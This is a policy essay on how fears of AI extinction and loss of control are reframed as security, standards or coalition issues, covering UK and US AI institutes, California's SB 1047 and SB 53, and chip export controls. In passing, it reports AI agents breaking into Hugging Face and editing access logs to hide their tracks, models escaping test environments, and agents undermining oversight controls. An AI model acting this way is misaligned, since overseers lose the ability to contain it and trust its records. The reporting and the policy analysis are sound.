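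Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might object that the obvious policy is a halt, and that "Superintelligence Strategy" gave it up to be taken seriously by hawks. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Those are doubts about whether a halt would work, so even people who are very frightened of AI can accept them. The paper also expects deterrence to postpone superintelligence, and it says the threat of sabotage would help states demand inspections from one another. Its proposal is close to a halt backed by inspections and threats, though it would eventually allow slow recursive self-improvement under international supervision.

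"Superintelligence Strategy" also includes a recommendation that hawks would not want to hear. It advises against trying to protect AI companies' secrets from the best foreign spies, because doing so could take years, drive away Chinese researchers and raise the danger of sabotage.

"Superintelligence Strategy" shows the most tension between its security framing and its fear of losing control when it discusses competitiveness. It calls AI-enabled weapons, and careful use of AI in military command, "increasingly essential". But it also warns that armies will become unable to do without AI, and that people could lose control this way without a dramatic coup. Its remedies include keeping meaningful human control over command systems and giving AI agents legal duties of loyalty to the people they serve, but a defence ministry could easily buy the weapons and neglect those duties.

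Deterrence may also fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, crediting the writer Robert Wright, noted that a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects and apparently wasn't. This is weak evidence, because the attacks that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind are often meant to look like ordinary faults. If the critics are right, the strategy won't protect the officials who follow it, but it could still be honest advice.

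### From safety to security in London

Governments were changing their language too. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", according to a later eWeek article. The risks named in the launch announcement ranged from social harms such as bias to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted him saying the institute's work "won't change". The release listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. It said the institute would not focus on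 bias or freedom of speech, and it did not mention loss of control.

Ten days later Kyle brought it back in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), citing an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle said that nobody knew the full extent of these risks but the country must not ignore them, and that the institute would be critical to this work. Kyle (2025) used the same passage in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, and told her that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

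Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute had "always" had. That is too strong, because its original goal included social harms, which the renaming removed. Loss of control remained part of its work. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems in line with human intentions. The fund is better evidence that this research survived than a minister's assurance.

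By the dam engineer's standard, the announcement conveyed the policy but left out much of the size of the risk. Members of Parliament learned that models might be dangerous in themselves, but not that some of the scientists involved had human extinction in mind. The press release, which probably had far more readers, left out even the first point. But there is no public sign that Kyle privately feared extinction and chose milder words. He may have ranked the risks as he saw them, in which case he wasn't hiding a greater fear.

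### From safety to standards in Washington

The American institute had a strong interest in national security before it was renamed. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*. The institute's broader plans covered potential and emerging risks of advanced models in general.

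On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The new centre would still test models for risks to national security, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also be industry's main contact in government, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and resist burdensome foreign regulation.

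Lutnick's list did not include loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add, because much of the case for worrying about it rests on forecasts. The centre's duty to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" comes close, but Lutnick assigned it for adversaries' systems. An evaluator who can find hidden behaviour in a Chinese model could presumably look for it in an American one, though Lutnick's instruction did not call for that.

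Observers disagreed about whether the institute's mission had changed along with its name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the institute keeping its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

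The centre's later work gives some support to both. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. The release also said that the agreements with developers now reflected Lutnick's instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* judged that the core function had stayed largely the same, but described it as testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in 2026 the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of "the loudest silence". So at least one senior official there had thought about loss of control for years, and had said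 so publicly.

The subject returned in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that they cover agents that act without instruction and undermine the controls meant to preserve human oversight. This is loss of control on a small scale, described in cybersecurity terms. The practices call for developers to watch for such behaviour, shut it down, and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work.

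Describing a rogue AI agent as a cybersecurity incident implies that someone can still contain it and recover. People who fear extinction worry about the case in which nobody can. Incident-response practices are useful to them too, since a developer who catches small escapes may prevent a large one, but an official who knew only the guidance would think of a rogue agent as something to clean up after. Some of the policy survived in Washington, but the claims about how large the risk is and how it ranks against other risks did not.

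Congress could make that permanent. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have a renamed centre evaluate risks to national and economic security, specifying cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The centre could evaluate loss of control only under general clauses, such as one that lets the director do whatever else she thinks necessary. Governments could not use information that companies shared under the bill to regulate those companies. Someone who supported the centre in the hope of getting dangerous models stopped would find that it could identify them but had no power to stop them.

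### The charge of co-option

Khlaaf and Myers West think the security frame has a more serious problem than lost detail. They work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the power of technology companies, and published their paper in April 2025, a month after Hendrycks and his co-authors published theirs.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from how engineers decide that something is safe enough, which first requires a society to settle how much harm it will accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. In the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts have settled such limits together. Nobody has agreed on limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own, citing a race with China and "speculative"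 existential risks. An ordinary malfunction seems minor compared with defeat or extinction, so the armed forces accept systems that older safety standards would reject. Developers also borrow terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from engineering and give them weaker meanings, which makes untested systems look tested. All this weakens national security, they argue, because adversaries can exploit unreliable systems.

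The argument groups together people who want opposite things. Some who talk about the race with China want to remove restraints, while many who talk about extinction want to slow or stop the race. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that competition would push leaders into accepting risks they shouldn't, and their critics agree. The limit Hendrycks and colleagues wanted was also far stricter than any racing government would choose. But Compton's three in a million was a limit on the chance of destroying the world. It doesn't help decide how often a targeting system may mistake a bus for a tank, which is the kind of failure Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind. "Superintelligence Strategy" is enthusiastic about AI weapons, so that is a fair question to raise about it.

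The renamed institutes offer a way to check whether a security label changes policy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using advanced AI in defence. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks. Both accounts could be true, and the new name doesn't confirm or rule out either.

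The evidence from Washington is stronger. In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. As a civilian agency, the centre could share findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts doubted this would continue if security agencies gained more control. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that by November the centre still wasn't publishing and that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House. In the same article, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that treating model safety as a national security matter brings executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

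Secrecy also matters to people who fear extinction. Classified work lets evaluators test things they could never discuss in public, and the centre went on testing after it stopped publishing. But if it found that a model was hiding its goals, outside scientists couldn't check the finding, and voters wouldn't know to ask about it. An adviser who chose the security frame to get the official's attention may not have wanted this, but security officials ordinarily keep alarming information secret.

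A security label doesn't always weaken an institute's work, as the British case shows. Britain adopted the label more openly than the United States did, yet the reports OpenAI published on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. The British institute also has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

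## Different reasons for the same rule: coalitions behind AI bills

A minister can rename an institute alone, but a bill needs a majority, and its members seldom support the bill for the same reason. A union may back an AI safety law because it distrusts large employers, while the group that helped draft the law fears that AI could cause human extinction. Because the union can support the law without sharing that fear, the group may feel no need to mention it.

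### Agreeing on the result

Judges who sit together face a version of this problem. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) explains how people who disagree about justice can still decide cases. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the fundamental principle. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Suppose two judges think a factory should pay for poisoning a stream, one because it gives factories a reason to be careful and the other because wrongdoers owe something to their victims. They can rule that a company must pay to clean up solvent it has tipped into drinking water, without deciding which reason is right.

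Sunstein counted this as a strength because it keeps a society stable and lets people with very different convictions show each other respect. In his Tanner lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion. He opened them with John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ about the ultimate standard of right and wrong often agree on intermediate aims.

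The two judges know that they disagree. They have argued about it in chambers and probably in print, so a short judgment doesn't mislead either of them.

### The proposal for AI

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) proposed that people in AI policy work this way. The field had loosely divided into those worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those worried about what much more advanced systems might do. Stix and Maas thought policymakers would listen to the community if it were united but treat it as a set of interest groups if it quarrelled.

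They set two conditions. The disagreement has to be one that nobody is likely to settle soon, or that nobody has time to settle, and there has to be an urgent practical problem that both sides want solved. They used historical examples to argue that unity helps. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left their field with an oversimplified public image. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. A few chosen cases can't show that unity made the difference, but the advice is plausible.

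Stix and Maas suggested several areas where people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks might agree. Both could support norms for publishing research that others might misuse, the first group because criminals might exploit vulnerable people and the second because somebody might one day release a very dangerous system. Both could also support international rules on military AI, measures against AI-made disinformation, and restrictions on technology that lets governments or companies steer what people see and believe. In supporting those restrictions, the first group would be thinking of commercial surveillance, and the second of a regime that used AI to impose its values on every later generation.

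Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement on policy without agreement on the reasons is brittle, because AI may change and the partners may unexpectedly find that they no longer agree. It is also a stopgap, and two groups that settle quickly on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led both to a better one. Stix and Maas also acknowledged that they were assuming AI policy was urgent, which others might dispute. They warned against agreement on phrases such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests would be a real agreement.

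Their proposal asked people to set aside a quarrel that both camps had been having in public for years. Neither camp would have been surprised to hear what the other believed.

### SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced a bill of this kind, covering only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have made developers write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead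 of by how people used them.

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California usually means that they helped to shape it and lobbied for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the political sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which had publicly stated its concern about extinction in 2023. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, began in 2020 by campaigning against algorithms that help to decide who is released before trial. Economic Security California Action works on guaranteed income and corporate power. It had an obvious interest in CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups, which had little to do with catastrophe.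 Groups with such different histories can all want AI companies to test their products without agreeing on why.

The bill defined critical harm in four ways:

- mass casualties from a weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) that a model caused or materially helped someone to make or use;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
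- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct would be a crime requiring at least recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

SB 1047 covered loss of control, though not under that name. The third definition covers a model that does serious damage on its own, and the safety incidents that developers had to report included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The findings, where the legislature gave its reasons, put less emphasis on loss of control. The legislature warned there of AI "not properly subject to human controls", but the threats it named were weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack tools that people would use AI to make, so someone who read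 only the findings would have taken SB 1047 for a weapons bill.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 1047 already listed among the hazards a model that "autonomously engages" in what would be crimes if a person committed them, if it caused at least $500 million in damage. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter calling for a pause, also told journalists in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that critical harms included those from a model's "own autonomous actions".

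### The charge of disguise

Opponents treated SB 1047 as a bill about extinction anyway. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it leaned heavily towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms already happening, such as misinformation and discrimination. Her complaint was about priorities, and whether it was fair doesn't depend on Wiener's motives. The further charge of dishonesty is that people who feared extinction disguised their bill as an ordinary public-safety law.

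Wiener's words give the charge some support. In his statement in the committee's analysis, he mentioned medicine, wildfire forecasting and the damage done by leaving new technology unchecked over the past decade, but not extinction or loss of control. At a news conference in August, according to Fortune (2024), he called the bill "reasonable, light-touch" and said it would help California get ahead of "the risks that are present with any powerful technology". Most powerful technologies can't wipe out humanity, so if Wiener had extinction in mind, his phrase understated it about as much as Altman's "significant harm to the world" had the year before.

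But the official analysis that carried Wiener's mild statement used much stronger language. It opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The Assembly committee then used the same words to describe what the bill was meant to guard against, and it reprinted the Center for AI Safety's statement in full. Any legislator who read the first page of the analysis knew that extinction was one of the reasons for the bill, and so knew much more than a voter who saw only the news conference.

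The bill's supporters mostly answered their critics by arguing that its burden was small. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the bill would affect very few developers and that the leading ones already did similar testing under voluntary commitments to the White House. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous". This might reassure a startup founder, but it doesn't answer questions about motive. A better answer would have been that the sponsor most worried about extinction had published that worry a year earlier, with hundreds of signatures, and that the bill's other reasons were good enough to persuade people who didn't share it.

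Supporters' different reasons did matter for one duty in SB 1047, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. It covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. A shutdown would stop someone who was misusing a model through the developer's own service, but not a terrorist who had stolen a copy. The duty is most useful when the danger comes from the model itself. A legislator who supported the bill only because of weapons could have given up this duty in negotiations and felt he had lost little, just as the senator in the earlier example might exempt models that had never seen biological data.

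### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener turned their report into a new bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes it as much narrower than its predecessor. The law mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't set a level of safety they must meet.

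Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, and the Secure AI Project, which works on severe AI risks, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic supported the bill. So did the Service Employees International Union and several groups worried that AI could go rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The union had at least one reason of its own to be interested, since labour organisations would get three of the fourteen seats on the body planning CalCompute.

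The text of 5 September 2025 defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must be doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with "no meaningful human oversight" in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

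This time the bill stated the fear openly in its list of reportable incidents, which included "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The break-out of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't fit the clause on loss of control because nobody died, but the agents edited access logs to cover their tracks, which comes close to the clause on deception.

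The duties became weaker as the wording became plainer. Lawmakers dropped the outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. Mentioning loss of control didn't sink the proposal in Sacramento in 2025, as many in AI policy had believed it would, but that may be because the law required so little of anyone.

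The threshold of 50 casualties is also easy to misread. It is low enough for a sceptic to accept, because he can picture a hacked chemical plant, but the law treats 51 deaths and human extinction as the same kind of event. Somebody who learned about AI from SB 53 would know that models might escape control, but not that some of the bill's supporters feared extinction. To learn that, he would have to look up the supporters, which in most cases would not take long.

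### The moratorium vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws, including any like SB 53, for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment after rejecting a compromise she had been negotiating. She wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Republican governors objected to the federal government overruling them. Unions and child-safety groups also opposed the moratorium, as did AI safety groups, who wanted states to be free to address catastrophic risks while Congress did nothing.

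The vote is an unusually clear example of Sunstein's idea. The partners only had to agree to delete a passage, not on what should replace it, and they had all said publicly why they objected. The coalition was also as fragile as Stix and Maas would have predicted. The day after the vote, a governor who cared about states' rights and a researcher who cared about extinction had no policy in common. The 99 votes are therefore not evidence that the Senate was worried about loss of control, and an advocate who cited them as such would be misleading people.

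A September 2026 letter from ten House members of both parties has the opposite weakness, because they agreed on a warning but not on a rule. They asked their leaders to move quickly on AI legislation after companies disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) quotes them as warning of "profound implications for economic and national security" and of "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They didn't explain what a true catastrophe would be, so one signatory could have been thinking of a banking collapse and another of extinction. That would be fine if both had read and accepted the same rule. But the signatories mentioned dozens of bills without choosing one, which let them agree without accepting anything that some of them might dislike.

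### Jobs, children and data centres

By spring 2026 some people who feared extinction wanted to go beyond bills and build a popular movement with campaigners who had other complaints about AI. They had reason to think they couldn't build one alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that a San Francisco march against the AI race in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It also cited a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

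Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argued that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these issues symptoms and said the disease was a small group of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, said his main concern was extinction but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wanted AI safety advocates to seek out parents and people who live near data centres.

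Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued that a movement that took up everyone's complaints would eventually stop campaigning about extinction, and that popular demands, such as a halt to building data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also worried that a badly run popular movement would waste the experts' credibility. McCoy replied that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever had organised voters behind them would shape the result.

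Leicht's fear that extinction would get lost is reasonable, and so far the evidence is mixed. SB 53 kept loss of control in its text with a union's support, and the duties dropped from the bill were dropped mainly to satisfy industry. If the problem is unaccountable billionaires, as McCoy argues, a government could solve it by taking over the laboratories and building superintelligence itself under democratic supervision. That might please many of McCoy's allies on the left, but someone who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence would be just as frightened as before.

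### Partners who don't know

In a hypothetical case, a man in Ohio objects to a data centre behind his children's school, and an organiser offers to help. She finds him a lawyer, books the hall and writes his testimony about noise and electricity bills, all of which is accurate. She doesn't tell him that she is helping because she thinks AI may kill everyone and wants to slow the construction of the computers that train it.

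After some months the company offers to build twenty miles away and to pay for its own power supply. This gives the man what he wanted, but the organiser gains almost nothing, because the same chips will train the same models at the new site. She advises him to refuse, and he can't understand why.

If he had known her reason from the start, they could have parted amicably at this point, or he could have looked for another lawyer before he needed one. Stix and Maas warned that partners who leave out their reasons won't know where their agreement will break down. In Ohio, only she knew where it would break down. Sunstein's judges aren't in that position, so his defence of their silence doesn't apply to hers.

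Much can be said in the organiser's defence. She never claimed to care mainly about electricity bills. Her involvement didn't make the man's objections any less sound, and he got the data centre moved. Local campaigns don't usually ask volunteers to explain their motives. Some philosophers, the convergence theorists of public reason, hold that a law can be justified even if each citizen accepts it for a different reason. She might also fear that one sentence about extinction would let the company's lawyers portray the whole campaign as a cult.

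These points are strong when two people merely vote the same way, but they get weaker as one starts to act for the other. The man let the organiser write his testimony and advise him on an offer, and he believed she was working for what he wanted. An ally who negotiates for someone is in much the same position as the aide advising her senator, and owes that person similar candour. The organiser would have owed the man very little if she had only stood beside him holding a placard.

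The size of the coalition also matters. A union that joins a list of supporters in Sacramento can leave if the bill changes, and it has staff who can look up the other names, which the man in Ohio did not. In coalitions like SB 53's, the organisations knew, or could easily have found out, that some of their partners feared extinction, so Sunstein's defence applies to them reasonably well. It applies less well to their members if the leaders never passed this on.

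Advocates can campaign on other issues without hiding their main concern. Sherman told a journalist that extinction was his primary concern in the same conversation in which he recommended talking about children and data centres. The organiser could have been as open at the first meeting by saying, "I'm mostly here because I think this technology could get out of control, but I'd like to help with your school." That would have taken a few seconds and let the other man decide whether it bothered him.

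### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The organiser might still say that she kept quiet for his sake. Many people who work on present harms have asked those who fear extinction to talk about it less, because they think public attention is limited and extinction takes up too much of it. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the editors were right, leaving out extinction would be considerate to one's allies.

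Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the theory with 10,800 people in three online experiments. Participants in the three main groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

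Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. On a five-point scale, it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study, which had 3,000 American participants, and by 0.25 in the third, which had 4,800. Their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could have been chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

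In the second study, however, with 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study found no such effect, and its estimate was slightly positive, but it recruited only Americans, so the British participants in the second study may have reacted differently. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary.

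Critics of extinction talk often worry about its effect on research budgets and committee timetables, which these experiments couldn't measure. Showing people five headlines can't reveal what two years of alarming news does to either. People can worry more about everything at once, but a legislature has a limited number of hearing days. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

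California offers a rough test of whether fights over catastrophic AI risk keep legislatures from dealing with present harms. By his own count, Governor Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, on matters such as deepfakes, in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. The legislature had passed them in the same session as the most prominent fight over catastrophic AI risk that any American state had yet seen. One state in one year doesn't settle the matter, and nobody knows what else the legislature would have passed without SB 1047.

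Still, an advocate who hides her fear of extinction to protect her allies' causes is guarding against a harm that researchers have looked for and mostly not found. She may also have a more self-interested reason to keep quiet. Participants in the same experiments consistently rated existential harms as less likely than present ones, so an advocate who wants a larger audience has good reason to talk about jobs instead.

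## Chip export controls argued as competition with China

Advocates in Washington can also find an audience by talking about China, and that argument has succeeded most with computer chips. Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, so a government that controls who can buy the chips has some control over who can build the models. China hawks, the politicians and analysts who want a harder line against Beijing, value this as a way to hold back the Chinese army, while people who fear losing control of AI value it because chips are one of the few points where anyone could slow AI down or inspect it.

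### The official reasons, 2022 to 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), said that advanced chips and supercomputers could be used for weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. It required licences for the chips and for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and chip factories, and it extended its controls to more foreign-made products.

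A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules, saying it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarised the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. This went further than keeping chips out of weapons. Someone frightened of AI itself would want to delay its development in every country, including the United States.

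In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits, and for the first time the government controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House warned in a fact sheet that in the wrong hands powerful AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks and run mass surveillance.

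The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nothing replaced it for eighteen months. In the meantime, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

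In April 2025 US officials halted exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the limits, and three months later they allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales, and said this would protect national security and keep America's lead in AI.

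On 15 November 2026 the government issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

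The bureau emphasized that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule. Representative John Moolenaar supported it, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", the same reason Trump had given for selling chips to China.

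### Nvidia before Congress

The new rule came while Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The inquiries centre on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought nearly $12 billion worth of chips from Nvidia between March 2024 and June 2025. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren set out the allegations in a letter to Nvidia that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) released on 2 December. They asked whether chips had passed through Singapore on their way to China, and why Nvidia had stopped listing its Singapore sales separately while investigators were looking into Megaspeed. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers' headquarters showed better than their billing addresses where its revenue came from.

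The investigation became a scandal in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair. The woman, according to press reports, was a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board brought him back eleven days later after Trump pressed it to.

Two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reported that several senators raised his November 2025 statement that Nvidia had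 found "no diversion". He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

Democrats are also investigating the government. In a November letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Wyden and Representative Richard Neal described how Trump collects his share of the H200 sales. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the administration routes them through the United States for a security review and charges a tariff on arrival, on the legal ground that semiconductor imports threaten national security. Wyden and Neal called this an attempt to mask an unconstitutional export tax. Other Democrats want to know whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* reported that no congressional inquiry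 had established this by late November.

Moolenaar thought the scandal reflected on Huang's policy views as well as his conduct. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) quotes him saying that Huang had been "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls" and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion." The scandal is a reason to check Huang's factual claims, especially about smuggling. But his main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market where it can improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* rightly judged that this argument still held after his fall, because its soundness depends on what Huawei can build.

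The scandal changed what Congress was willing to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking equipment.

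### Did fear of extinction move anyone?

The official reasons above do not include extinction or loss of control. Export rules exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so an official who worried about extinction would probably still have written about weapons. But the documents contain no evidence that anyone who wrote the rules had that worry. It is least likely to have motivated the November 2026 rule, because the president whose administration issued it had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax two months earlier.

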